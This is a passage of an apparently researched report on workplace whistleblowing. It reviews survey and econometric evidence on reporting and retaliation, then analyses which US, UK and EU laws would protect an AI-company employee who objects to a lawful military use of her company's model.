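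Other surveys give very different figures. IR Impact's *Where next for business ethics?* (2012) reports a rate of 22% in an earlier American survey from the same series, up from 15% two years before. For its *Global Integrity Report*, the consultancy EY asked people whether they had suffered retaliation or seen something bad happen to someone who reported misconduct, and 16% of employees and about 40% of board members said yes. EY's question covers more kinds of experience than ECI's, yet a much smaller share of employees said yes. ECI's rate is probably higher because it counts only people who had reported something.

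### Why retaliation rates are hard to read

ECI (2021) measures the retaliation that employees "perceived" after reporting. Suppose a researcher reports a problem in March and gets a poor performance review in April. She can't tell whether her manager wrote it because he resented her report or because he thought her work was poor. She could also miss real retaliation. If he quietly takes her name off a list for promotion, she will say in the survey that nothing happened.

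A single retaliation rate also mixes small harms with large ones. In the 2012 results, retaliation ranged from snubs by colleagues to pay cuts, and a researcher who relies on their salary would want to know which to expect.

A bigger problem is that these rates cover only the people who chose to report. Suppose 100 employees see something wrong, and their managers would punish 20 of them for reporting it. If all 100 report, the retaliation rate is 20%. If 15 of those 20 keep quiet because they expect to be punished, 85 people report and five are punished, so the rate falls to about 6%. The company now looks much safer for people who report, although its managers are just as willing to punish them.

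Trends over time don't show how much retaliation deters people from reporting either. In the 2012 results, 65% of the Americans who saw wrongdoing had reported it, a record at the time, even though retaliation had gone up. ECI surveyed more than 5,000 American employees in December 2017, and its *Global Workplace Survey* showed another national record for reporting and a doubling of retaliation. Perhaps managers had more people to punish because more employees reported wrongdoing, or perhaps employees had become more willing to call ordinary friction retaliation. Reporting in the United States then fell between 2020 and 2023. IBE, a British business-ethics institute, found American employees about as likely to experience retaliation in 2024 as in 2021. Too much else changed in those years, including a pandemic, to say how much fear of retaliation contributed to the fall in reporting.

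Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (May 2026), a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, found that one-third of workers feared negative consequences if they reported misconduct. Outten & Golden is a law firm that represents employees against their employers, so it benefits from publicity about retaliation, but its figure isn't implausibly high compared with ECI's.

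### Intending to report and doing it

Fewer than half of employees who witness misconduct report it, although more than 85% say they would, according to Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture*. Gallup polling in Wetherell and Pendell's *Only 4 in 10 Employees Report Unethical Behavior* similarly found that 40% of employees who knew of unethical behaviour reported it, down seven percentage points from before the pandemic.

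Ethisphere, which sells ethics services to companies, says fear of retaliation is the main reason for the gap. In the Cornell survey about ordinary workplace problems, more people cited futility than fear. The results may differ because reporting misconduct means accusing someone who could retaliate, which is usually not true of complaining about a clumsy procedure. Ethisphere also found that many people doubt their company will hold wrongdoers to account, which is one way reporting can seem futile.

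*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) examined the difference between intention and action more systematically, pooling 193 correlations from 26 samples with 18,781 people in total. Each correlation measured how closely some feature of the person, the workplace or the wrongdoing was associated with either reporting or saying one would report. The features predicted people's intentions better than their actions, so studies of intentions alone will tend to overestimate how well these features explain who speaks up.

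Correlations can't show what causes what. If employees with supportive managers report more often, the support may have encouraged them, or their managers may have become supportive because the reports were useful. Evidence on what employees actually do has also been slow to improve. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, notes that scholars have complained for decades about studies that ask students about hypothetical cases, but since 2005 have hardly tested whether the answers predict behaviour.

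If an AI company asks its staff whether they would raise a safety concern, more will therefore probably say yes than would actually do so. The company would learn more by asking whether they have had a concern in the past year and what they did about it.

### When losing a job costs less

Surveys can't easily separate fear from the other reasons people stay quiet. Researchers can instead look for a change that makes dismissal less painful without changing the workplace. American states set their own unemployment benefits, and when a state raises them sharply, a fired warehouse worker is better off than he would have been otherwise, even though his employer is no more tolerant of complaints.

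Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases of this kind to test whether employees complain more when they have less to lose. They found that employees at individual sites filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator when benefits rose. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were justified. The effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations and weak internal controls, where the authors thought retaliation was more likely. This supports their explanation, because if generous benefits simply made people complain more, complaints should have risen at well-run companies too.

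An earlier version of the study, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimates that a law that fully protected whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. By that estimate, the risk of dismissal stops about 27% of the complaints employees would make if their jobs were safe (37 of every 137).

That comes close to measuring a chilling effect directly, since it estimates how many complaints are missing instead of asking people whether they feel afraid. But no state pays benefits generous enough to make dismissal painless, so the estimate relies on extrapolating well beyond the observed increases. It also leaves out employees who stay silent because they fear colleagues' resentment or think the regulator won't do anything.

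A few hundred dollars a week in benefits can matter a great deal to someone on warehouse wages, but would hardly affect an AI researcher who stands to lose $1.5 million in unvested shares. The equivalent for her would be a promise that she keeps her shares if the company dismisses her after she objects. Both the benefits and the promise reduce *C*, the harm from retaliation in the earlier inequality.

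### Paying people to report

American law also pays some people to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, an employee who knows that a company has defrauded the federal government can sue the company on the government's behalf, in what is called a *qui tam* suit, and keep a share of whatever the government recovers. She files the suit under seal, which keeps it secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If the department declines, she can usually continue alone. A court can order the company to pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Her share is normally 15% to 25% if the department joins and 25% to 30% if it doesn't.

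Suppose a researcher finds that her company told the Pentagon a model had passed tests that it failed, and that the government overpaid by $10 million as a result. Tripled, that is $30 million, and even the minimum share would give her $4.5 million. The reward, *R*, adds a term to the inequality:

*p × (B + R) > q × C*

With a 5% chance of winning, the reward is worth $225,000 to her on average. That is three times the $75,000 she expected to lose in the earlier example, so she should sue even if she doesn't care about the fraud at all. (The sum ignores lawyers' fees and years of waiting.)

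In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) studied who exposed frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 19% of them, compared with 16% for industry regulators, 14% each for the media and auditors, and 6% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices financial markets. Before a 2002 law tightened corporate oversight, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35% of the cases.

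According to the Whistleblowers Blog, an advocacy site, employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where most False Claims Act rewards arise because the government pays so many of the bills. The 19% figure covers all industries, including health care, so the share in other industries must have been lower than 19%.

Money is a plausible explanation for the gap, but health care differs from other industries in many ways. For example, false bills leave a paper trail that many clerks and nurses can see. The study also covers only frauds that came to light, so it may miss any frauds that employees in other industries knew about but didn't report.

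A later study, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), gets closer to showing cause by examining appeals-court decisions that increased whistleblowers' financial incentives under the Act. After the decisions, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share of them. If the money had mainly attracted people with weak cases, the government should have joined a smaller share. Heemin Lee studied state laws that offer similar rewards and found that these incentives can help deter fraud, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*

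Business groups object that rewards encourage employees to bypass their own company. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020) proposes limiting an employee's share to 10% if she sues without first using the company's internal reporting system. The institute, part of the US Chamber of Commerce, also wants to cap any award at $15 million, which it says would have saved the government at least $674 million in the ten largest cases over 25 years. In the example above, the 10% limit would cut the researcher's minimum reward from $4.5 million to $3 million if she skipped internal reporting, so she would still have a reason to sue but also a reason to try her managers first.

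The National Whistleblower Center (2019) replies that rewards have no detectable effect on whether employees first raise a concern inside the company. The Center campaigns for whistleblowers and is no more neutral than the Chamber. Data from a separate SEC reward programme support its claim, since about three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to raise the problem internally. The data cover only people whose tips succeeded, and those who went straight to the SEC may have been less likely to win an award. But if the pattern holds more widely, companies have usually had a chance to deal with the problem before a whistleblower goes to the government.

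### What an accusation does to the contract

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting*, found that federal agencies did not reduce the total value of their contracts with companies that whistleblowers had accused of fraud under the False Claims Act. A manager who depends on a government contract might still want to silence an employee who has found fraud, because he expects to lose the customer if it finds out.

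The agencies did change the terms, replacing about 14% of their "cost-plus" contracts with fixed-price ones, mainly for services. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays a company's costs plus a fee, so the company can inflate its costs. Under a fixed-price contract, the company has to absorb any overrun. An agency may have kept buying because it had no other supplier, or because nobody had yet proved the accusation. On average, though, the manager's fear of losing the business seems exaggerated.

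The Pentagon treated Anthropic much more harshly for refusing a contract term than it treated the contractors accused of fraud. One case can't establish a rule, but an executive could reasonably conclude that refusing the Pentagon a lawful use of her company's product is more dangerous for the business than being accused of defrauding the Pentagon. She would then worry more about her staff's objections to a lawful use than about their reports of fraud.

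The health-care figures can't show whether dependence on government sales makes employees less likely to speak up. When a company sells to the government, its employees may be rewarded for reporting wrongdoing, which should encourage them to report, but managers may also have more reason to stop them. Comparing companies that depend more and less on government sales would separate the two effects only if employees couldn't be rewarded for raising the concerns being studied.

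### Companies that receive more complaints

Many companies run a hotline where employees can report theft, harassment or false accounts. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) examines whether a rise in reports means that a company is getting worse. It uses nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded American companies, which a hotline provider shared with the researchers.

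A study summarised by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in both. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* adds that companies also did better when employees put more detail in their reports and managers followed them up more often, which the study also counted as "active" use.

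The likely explanation is that all large companies have problems, and a hotline with many calls gives managers a chance to fix them before a court or regulator gets involved. But a well-run company may simply have both a trusted hotline and good lawyers. In Security Magazine, Welch describes the results as correlations, including one between more reports and higher profits. He and Stubben used data covering 2004 to 2017 from NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines and so has a commercial interest in the result.

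This makes a low number of safety reports in a year harder to interpret at an AI company. If the company says its staff raised only three safety concerns about military work, they may have had only three, or they may have had others that they didn't trust anyone enough to raise. An outsider would want to know how many employees worked on the contract and what happened to the three concerns.

### What AI staff say about their own companies

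*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

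The 82% figure is less alarming than it looks. In interviews by Milliken and colleagues, 85% of employees in other industries had also felt unable to raise something important, so AI workers may be no different. Movchan also asked about safety, capability and accuracy together, so someone who once let an inflated accuracy figure pass in a sales presentation counts the same as someone who thought a model could help an amateur make a weapon. Applying the result to OpenAI or Google DeepMind would require knowing how many people the agency surveyed, how it found them, and whether any worked there.

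Many of Movchan's respondents feared being blacklisted, which suggests they doubt that rival companies would be eager to hire someone who fell out with an employer over safety. Lovely's argument that AI researchers are too valuable to punish may hold for the most sought-after ones, but many respondents evidently don't expect it to protect them. The fear of losing equity also fits the earlier calculations about unvested shares. Neither answer was about military contracts.

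The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, and Coventry University have designed a survey that is better suited to the question. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers what they know about reporting channels, what stops them from speaking up, and how their company evaluates concerns. Respondents can skip any question, including the one about where they work.

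Anonymity makes it hard to know who is answering the survey. AIWI recruits through entry points it considers trustworthy, includes questions that only someone inside a lab should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. It promises not to collect metadata, meaning technical traces such as when and how someone connects, but also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to spot impostors. Technical employees may notice the discrepancy, and the most frightened of them may leave the survey.

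People with a grievance or an interest in whistleblowing are also more likely to answer an open invitation. AIWI has said it won't compare or rank companies, which should reassure respondents who don't want to embarrass their employer. But this means the published results won't show whether staff speak up less at the companies with the most military business.

AIWI has also interviewed current and former employees of leading AI companies, though it doesn't say how many. Its *Call on AI Companies* (2025) reports that many don't know about, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using them. Of the six companies AIWI examined, only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy at the time. Employees elsewhere could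 presumably find the policy on their company's intranet, but those worried about who can see their searches might prefer to read a public copy on their own phones.

AIWI is campaigning for companies to publish these policies, and people who already distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to it. Its count of public cases depends less on whom it interviewed. AIWI lists six AI insiders who raised concerns under their own names and 16 anonymous cases, so about three in four hid their identity. The list omits people who kept quiet and those whose company listened. Researchers at the University of Manchester argue that workplace culture prevents AI engineers from acting on ethical risks they recognise, and plan to test this in a larger survey.

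### From fraud to lawful uses

Most of this research concerns misconduct, such as fraud, unsafe workplaces or broken company rules. The unemployment study probably applies best to objections about lawful uses, because people can fear losing their job without having seen a crime. But the workers in that study were able to complain to a regulator that could inspect the site and fine the owner. A researcher who objects to a lawful military contract can appeal only to her company's executives, who may already have signed it. Because such objections have so little chance of success, making dismissal less costly would probably produce fewer extra objections at her company than it did in the warehouses.

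The findings on rewards hardly apply to objections about how a model is used. Under the False Claims Act, the employee gets a share of the money the government recovers. If the Pentagon is getting exactly the use of a model that it paid for, it has no loss to recover, so *R* is zero. A researcher could earn millions by proving that her company faked a safety test, but nothing by arguing that the model shouldn't choose targets even if it passed. Someone who mainly objects to the targeting would have a financial reason to look for a faked test.

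Dyck, Morse and Zingales also found, in the 2009 version of their paper, that access to information makes people more likely to expose a fraud. That finding should apply to lawful uses too. In the companies they studied, an employee might come across false invoices herself. On a classified network, however, the military's own staff are best placed to see what a model is doing, so it is risky to rely on AI companies' staff to notice misuse.

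It is less clear whether retaliation would be more or less common. A manager has less reason to hate an employee who objects to a lawful contract than one who reports fraud, because the objection usually threatens only his bonus, while the report may send him to prison. But he may also have less reason to worry about punishing the employee who objects, because she hasn't accused anyone of breaking the law.

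## Does the law protect an employee who objects to a lawful use?

Suppose a policy analyst works in an AI company's San Francisco office and holds a security clearance because she advises on a Pentagon contract. She learns that a military unit is using the company's model on a classified network to identify people in drone footage. The use is lawful, and the company has agreed to allow "any lawful use". But she has seen tests in which the model mistook one man for another about once in 20 tries, and she emails her managers that soldiers relying on it will kill the wrong person. They thank her and change nothing. She tells a member of the House of Representatives, then a newspaper, and the company fires her.

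American employers can generally dismiss someone for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so the analyst needs a statute that covers both what she said and whom she told. Most whistleblower laws protect reports that someone has broken the law, and some also protect reports of a specific danger to the public. A use permitted under an "any lawful use" clause is lawful by definition, so she has to rely on the protection for reports of danger, which not every statute includes. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that OpenAI and DeepMind staff complained about this gap in their 2024 open letter.

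Most of these statutes protect an employee who reasonably believes she has seen a violation, even if a court later disagrees. The analyst might have a claim if she thought the unit was breaking the Pentagon's own rules on autonomous weapons. But she loses that claim if she writes in her email that the use is legal and the company should stop it anyway.

### What a contractor's employee can report

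The closest fit is section 4701 of Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code. It forbids military contractors to dismiss, demote or otherwise discriminate against employees for disclosing evidence of gross mismanagement of a contract, gross waste of money, abuse of authority, a violation of law related to the contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

Congress defined "abuse of authority" as an arbitrary exercise of authority that is inconsistent with the Pentagon's mission or with the successful performance of a contract. A use that the Pentagon wants and has paid for will rarely fit that definition, so an employee who objects to it will usually have to rely on the remaining ground, danger.

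The law for federal civil servants contains almost the same phrase. One of its best-known cases involved Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police. The government fired her after she told the Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers to keep visitors to parks and monuments safe. In 2010 a federal appeals court assessed the danger by asking how likely the harm was, how soon it might come and how serious it would be. Chambers won her job back in 2011, more than six years after losing it.

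The analyst could do fairly well on those questions because she can point to an error rate, a current use and a possible death. Her case would be much weaker if she had written only that AI is too unreliable for war. A court would also have to decide whether "public" safety includes people abroad whom the American military is watching, and the company's lawyers would surely argue that it doesn't.

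Suppose instead that she had objected to the unit using the model to track American protesters with location data the unit had lawfully bought. She would worry more if the model worked better. But section 4701 would probably not protect her, because nobody's health or safety is obviously at risk.

The statute also protects her only if she tells certain people. They include members of Congress, inspectors general (the officials who investigate wrongdoing inside government agencies), law enforcement and the Pentagon staff who oversee the contract. A manager counts only if he is responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct, so she would be safer emailing a compliance lawyer than the head of sales. She wouldn't be protected if she told a newspaper. Chambers could win after talking to one because civil servants' protection doesn't depend on whom they tell when the information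 is unclassified and no statute forbids its release.

The analyst could also lose her protection for telling Congress if she talked to the newspaper. Under the statute, she has to show only that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her anyway. An unauthorised interview about a classified contract would be fairly strong evidence of that.

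The employee's complaint goes first to the Pentagon's inspector general, who has 180 days to report, or up to 360 if she agrees to an extension. The head of the agency then decides whether to order the company to reinstate her. For a contract with the Defense Department itself, that is Pete Hegseth, who ordered the "any lawful use" terms. If he denies her claim or hasn't ruled within 210 days of her complaint, she can sue and ask for a jury. The extension could lengthen that wait to about 13 months.

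Under one provision, a company may not punish an employee even if a Pentagon official asks it to, unless the official has the authority to give the order and the company has no choice but to obey. A phone call from an official saying he would be happier if the analyst were gone therefore does not excuse her employer for firing her. She might also have a First Amendment claim against the official, since the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech. Anthropic won its free-speech claim before Judge Lin, but that claim was over punishment of the company itself. But if no official mentions the analyst, and her manager fires her because he is worried about the next contract, she has a claim only against the company.

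The employee loses this protection if the drone footage belongs to an intelligence agency, because Section 4701 does not cover a contractor's employee whose disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activity, or who discovered the information while working for one. Several intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, are part of the Pentagon, so this could happen even if the company deals with no other department. A separate statute protects contractors' staff who take such concerns to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but it leaves enforcement to the executive branch rather than a jury.

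Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code applies nearly the same rules to contractors of other federal agencies, with the same exclusion for intelligence work.

### California's AI law and its exception

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first American state law with protections for staff at the companies building the most powerful models. According to National Law Review, the act bars employers from using any policy or contract to stop covered staff from disclosing a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Staff can take this information to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people with authority over them at work.

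The definitions in section 1107 of the California Labor Code would probably leave the analyst unprotected. The law covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and someone who advises on contract terms may not be one. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a unit that killed the wrong person in one incident after another would never reach the threshold. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed what amounts to a serious crime or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

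California's law might not protect an employee even if the use she objects to could cause a disaster, because it excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". An analysis by the California Legislature lists this exemption in the same set of amendments that dropped independent audits. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The exemption makes sense because a state can't easily supervise the US military, but it excludes the same uses that an "any lawful use" clause permits.

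California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the same code, covers almost every employee in the state. It protects those who report to managers or government agencies and those who refuse to take part in breaking the law. Under a newer rule, if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, courts presume retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. This presumption would be very useful to the analyst, who was dismissed quickly, but the law covers only violations of statutes and regulations, so the presumption doesn't apply to a report of a danger that breaks no law.

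She might also invoke sections 1101 and 1102 of the code, which bar employers from controlling their employees' political activities. California's courts have read "political activity" to include promoting a cause, which arguably covers asking Congress to ban a military use of AI. Her employer would answer that it fired her for disclosing confidential business, not for her politics. Her argument has some merit, but a cautious person would not risk $1.5 million in shares on it.

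### A better result in New York

The same analyst would have more protection under New York's general whistleblower law if she worked in that state. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects an employee who tells a supervisor or a public body about an employer's practice that she reasonably believes is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Congress and its members count as a public body. An employee normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer first, which the analyst did.

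The employee would have to show that the dangerous practice is her employer's. That would be difficult because the company sells the model and the military decides whom to look for, so she would have to argue that continuing to supply a model with a known fault is itself the dangerous practice. Her interview with the newspaper would still be unprotected.

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It deals mainly with safety plans and incident reports, so section 740 will probably remain the better protection for an employee there. Illinois's general whistleblower law has also included a danger clause since 2025. Employees of one company who raise the same objection to the same contract can therefore be protected in New York but perhaps not in California.

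### Objecting with colleagues

The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted" activity, in which employees act together for mutual aid or protection. It applies with or without a union, even when no one has broken the law. The analyst acted alone and for the sake of strangers, so the Act probably wouldn't protect her.

Suppose an employee and nine colleagues signed a letter asking for the right to refuse work on targeting. They would be asking to change their own working conditions, which the National Labor Relations Act was meant to cover. A letter asking the company to cancel the contract because of who might die would be less likely to be protected, since that cause is further from their own jobs. Google's settlement with Laurence Berland, whom it fired in 2019, left that kind of boundary unclear.

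The act doesn't cover supervisors, and courts have also excluded "managerial" employees, meaning people who make company policy or have real discretion in carrying it out. The labour board might therefore protect a policy analyst who only drafted memos but not one who helped decide what the company would sell. The directors and vice-presidents who signed the 2026 letter to Sundar Pichai almost certainly had no protection under the act.

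Employees can also lose protection because of how they protest. The Supreme Court ruled in 1953 that a television company could fire technicians who attacked the quality of its broadcasts in handbills that didn't mention their labour dispute. Employees who sign an open letter calling a model dangerous might also lose protection if the letter doesn't mention their own work.

### The bill in Congress

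Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with colleagues from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies who report violations of federal law, security flaws, or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The protection would cover reports to regulators, the attorney general, Congress or a supervisor with authority to act.

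The analyst would have an arguable case for her first two disclosures. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that she would have to show both the danger and a "failure to appropriately respond" to it, a condition for which they could find no precedent in federal whistleblower law. Her managers could reply that they held a meeting, considered her email and were satisfied that a soldier checks every match. A jury would then have to decide whether that response was appropriate.

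Gitau and colleagues are from two groups that support the bill and want to strengthen it. They recommend deleting that condition and protecting researchers who test a company's models without working for it. They also recommend treating an employer's withdrawal of a visa petition as retaliation. The bill does not address visas, so an analyst on a work visa could win her case and still have to leave the country.

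The bill's double back pay might also be less generous than it looks, because courts haven't settled whether it includes unvested shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, roughly half of it in equity. Suppose the analyst earned the same, with exactly half in cash, and spent a year out of work. If a court doubled only the cash half, she would receive $557,000, the same amount she lost that year. The doubling would only replace the year's equity, and she would get nothing for the shares due to vest later.

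In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress. That won't necessarily hurt a bill with three Democratic co-sponsors, but Grassley will no longer be in the majority.

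Other proposals could replace state protections as well as add federal ones. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft that would protect whistleblowers and override some state AI laws. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that two House members have proposed a package that would bring the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. If the package passed, staff in those states would need to check whether they were still protected against dismissal.

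### London and Brussels

If the analyst worked in London, she would have a better case. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm. One of these is a likely danger to the health or safety of "any individual". Nobody needs to have broken the law, and the individual can be anywhere in the world, so the American doubt about people abroad does not arise.

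The employee would still need to give facts, such as the error rate, because British courts don't protect a bare opinion. Her email to her managers would qualify for protection most easily. She could also make a disclosure to a member of Parliament on many subjects, provided that she reasonably believes her information is substantially true.

Unlike the American laws, the British act can also protect an employee who gives an interview to a newspaper. She must not do it for personal gain, and she must meet at least one further condition, such as having already told her employer much the same thing. Going to the press must also be reasonable in the circumstances, including how serious the danger is and what her employer did about it. A tribunal might think her hasty if she waited only a week after her email, but might not if she waited four months while the unit went on using the model.

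A whistleblower fired in Britain has seven days to ask a tribunal for an order that keeps her pay coming until the hearing, and compensation has no upper limit. But these protections would help her much less if she had objected to tracking protesters, unless she could show that the tracking broke privacy law or some other legal obligation.

The European Union's whistleblower directive also lets people go to the press in limited cases, for example when authorities have failed to act or the public faces imminent danger. Since August 2026 it has covered reports of AI Act violations. However, the Act doesn't apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. An analyst in Paris could report that the civilian version of a model broke the Act's testing rules, but the directive's coverage of the Act wouldn't protect her if she objected to the military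 version.

The table compares the laws, assuming that she reveals nothing classified.

| Law | Who is covered | What may be disclosed | To whom | Result for the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US contractor laws | Contractors' employees, except on intelligence work | Contract-related lawbreaking, gross waste, specific danger to the public | Congress, inspectors general, contract officials, managers who handle misconduct | Arguable for managers and Congress; none for the newspaper |
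| California SB 53 | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | Catastrophic risk, except from lawful federal activity; violations of the act | Managers, state attorney general, federal authorities | None |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Nearly all employees in the state | Violations of law | Managers, government agencies | None, unless she reasonably thinks the use illegal |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees in the state | An employer's illegal or dangerous practices | Supervisors, public bodies including Congress | Arguable for managers and Congress, if she worked there |
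| National Labor Relations Act | Non-supervisory employees acting together | Working conditions | Colleagues, managers, the public | Probably none, as she acted alone |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | AI companies' employees and contractors | Federal violations, security flaws, dangers the company mishandled | Managers, regulators, Congress | Arguable for managers and Congress |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Workers in Britain | Danger to anyone's health or safety, among other harms | Employer, regulators, MPs; sometimes the press | Good for managers; possible for the newspaper |
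| EU whistleblower directive | Workers in the EU | Violations of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Employer, authorities; sometimes the press | None under the AI Act, which excludes purely military use |

### What classification changes

The table's assumption is generous. The analyst's most persuasive facts are which unit uses the model, on whom, and with what results, and the government has classified all of them. If she gives them to a newspaper, she may go to prison, because none of these laws permits her to publish classified information. Section 4712 includes a sentence to prevent it from being read as permission. The British act doesn't protect a disclosure that is itself a crime, so she would also lose that act's protection if her disclosure broke the Official Secrets Act.

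She could tell the newspaper only what isn't classified, such as that her company has accepted "any lawful use" and that its models sometimes misidentify people. Those facts raise only a general worry. Most of the laws that help her require a specific danger, and she can't publish the facts that would show one because they are classified.

The analyst can most easily report to an inspector general, whose office has cleared investigators and secure rooms. Members of Congress can generally receive classified information, but reporting to them is harder because their aides need clearances and the government tells only a few members about its most sensitive programmes. If the analyst phones her representative's local office and explains the problem to whoever answers, she has probably committed a security violation.

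The government can also end her work without asking the company to fire her. If it suspends her clearance, she can no longer work on the contract, and her employer may have no other job for her. Federal rules forbid officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation, but she would have to take a complaint to reviewers inside the executive branch. The Supreme Court decided in 1988 that judges should generally not second-guess decisions about clearances.

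Most AI staff can't see how the military uses their model, so they have no secrets about that use to reveal. But they also have little evidence, and these statutes require it even from an employee who reasonably believes there is serious wrongdoing.

### What a contract can make her promise

An AI company can lawfully ask staff to agree to keep its code, customers and plans secret, and can usually ask departing staff to agree not to criticise it. It can't enforce those agreements against a disclosure that a statute protects. Under section 4701, employees can't lose their rights through "any agreement, policy, form, or condition of employment". British law voids a clause to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure.

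How much speech a gag clause can block depends on how much the whistleblower laws leave unprotected. If the analyst signs a promise never to criticise the company, she can still tell an inspector general that the model may get someone killed. But the clause probably stops her from writing an article arguing that the company shouldn't help the government watch lawful protesters. British law set the same limits on the DeepMind clause that Andreas Kirsch published. The clause could not stop a worker from reporting a danger, but it might still have stopped ordinary criticism.

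Trade-secret law has a similar gap. Since 2016, Americans have had immunity when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An error rate could well be a trade secret, and the immunity does not cover the analyst if she discloses it to complain about a lawful use.

A clause can also deter people it couldn't legally stop. OpenAI's exit agreements, which it later withdrew, are the best-known example. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, whistleblowers also alleged in a letter to the SEC that OpenAI had required staff to get its approval before making disclosures to federal authorities, and to give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI says it has since corrected its agreements. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection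 Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, uses the alleged chilling effect of such terms as a main argument for his bill.

But the bill would protect an employee only after she speaks, which does little for someone who has read her contract and decided not to risk speaking. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose copying an SEC rule that forbids companies from impeding reports to the agency in any way. The SEC can enforce that rule against the wording of a contract without finding anyone who stayed silent because of it.

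### Should the law protect more?

Wider protection would have drawbacks. An employee who can safely take any worry to the press may give competitors details of how a model works, or tell an enemy which military unit relies on it. She may also lack relevant facts. The analyst knows that the model is wrong once in 20 tries, but not whether soldiers check each match against other intelligence, or how often they were wrong without the model.

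Disagreements over policy are the hardest case. If the law protected everyone who lost an argument at work, a manager who overruled an analyst would have to consider the risk of a lawsuit before criticising her later work, and an employee who expected a bad review could protect herself by writing an objection first. Congress addressed this problem for federal civil servants by excluding disagreement with lawful policy decisions from their whistleblower law, unless the employee reasonably believes that her disclosure shows something like a legal violation or a specific danger. It would be odd for a private company's staff to have broader rights to oppose government policy than the government's own staff.

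Supporters of wider protection can answer most of this criticism by limiting where employees take their concerns. An inspector general or a congressional committee can hear a secret without publishing it. Gitau and colleagues would protect some public disclosures, where official channels have failed or the danger is imminent, but they would exclude classified information. Protecting the analyst's job also wouldn't give her a veto, since the company could hear her objection, keep employing her and continue with the contract.

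That doesn't fully answer the objection about policy. Juries would still have to decide whether a company fired someone for opposing surveillance or for being bad at her job, and they would sometimes get it wrong. Protecting every disagreement with a manager would be a mistake. The case for protecting reports to Congress is much stronger, even when the use is legal and endangers nobody's health. Even defenders of "any lawful use" want Congress to fix inadequate laws, which it can't do if nobody tells it about them. Under present law, a company can probably fire an analyst for telling Congress that the military is lawfully tracking protesters with the company's model.

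## What makes it safer to object?

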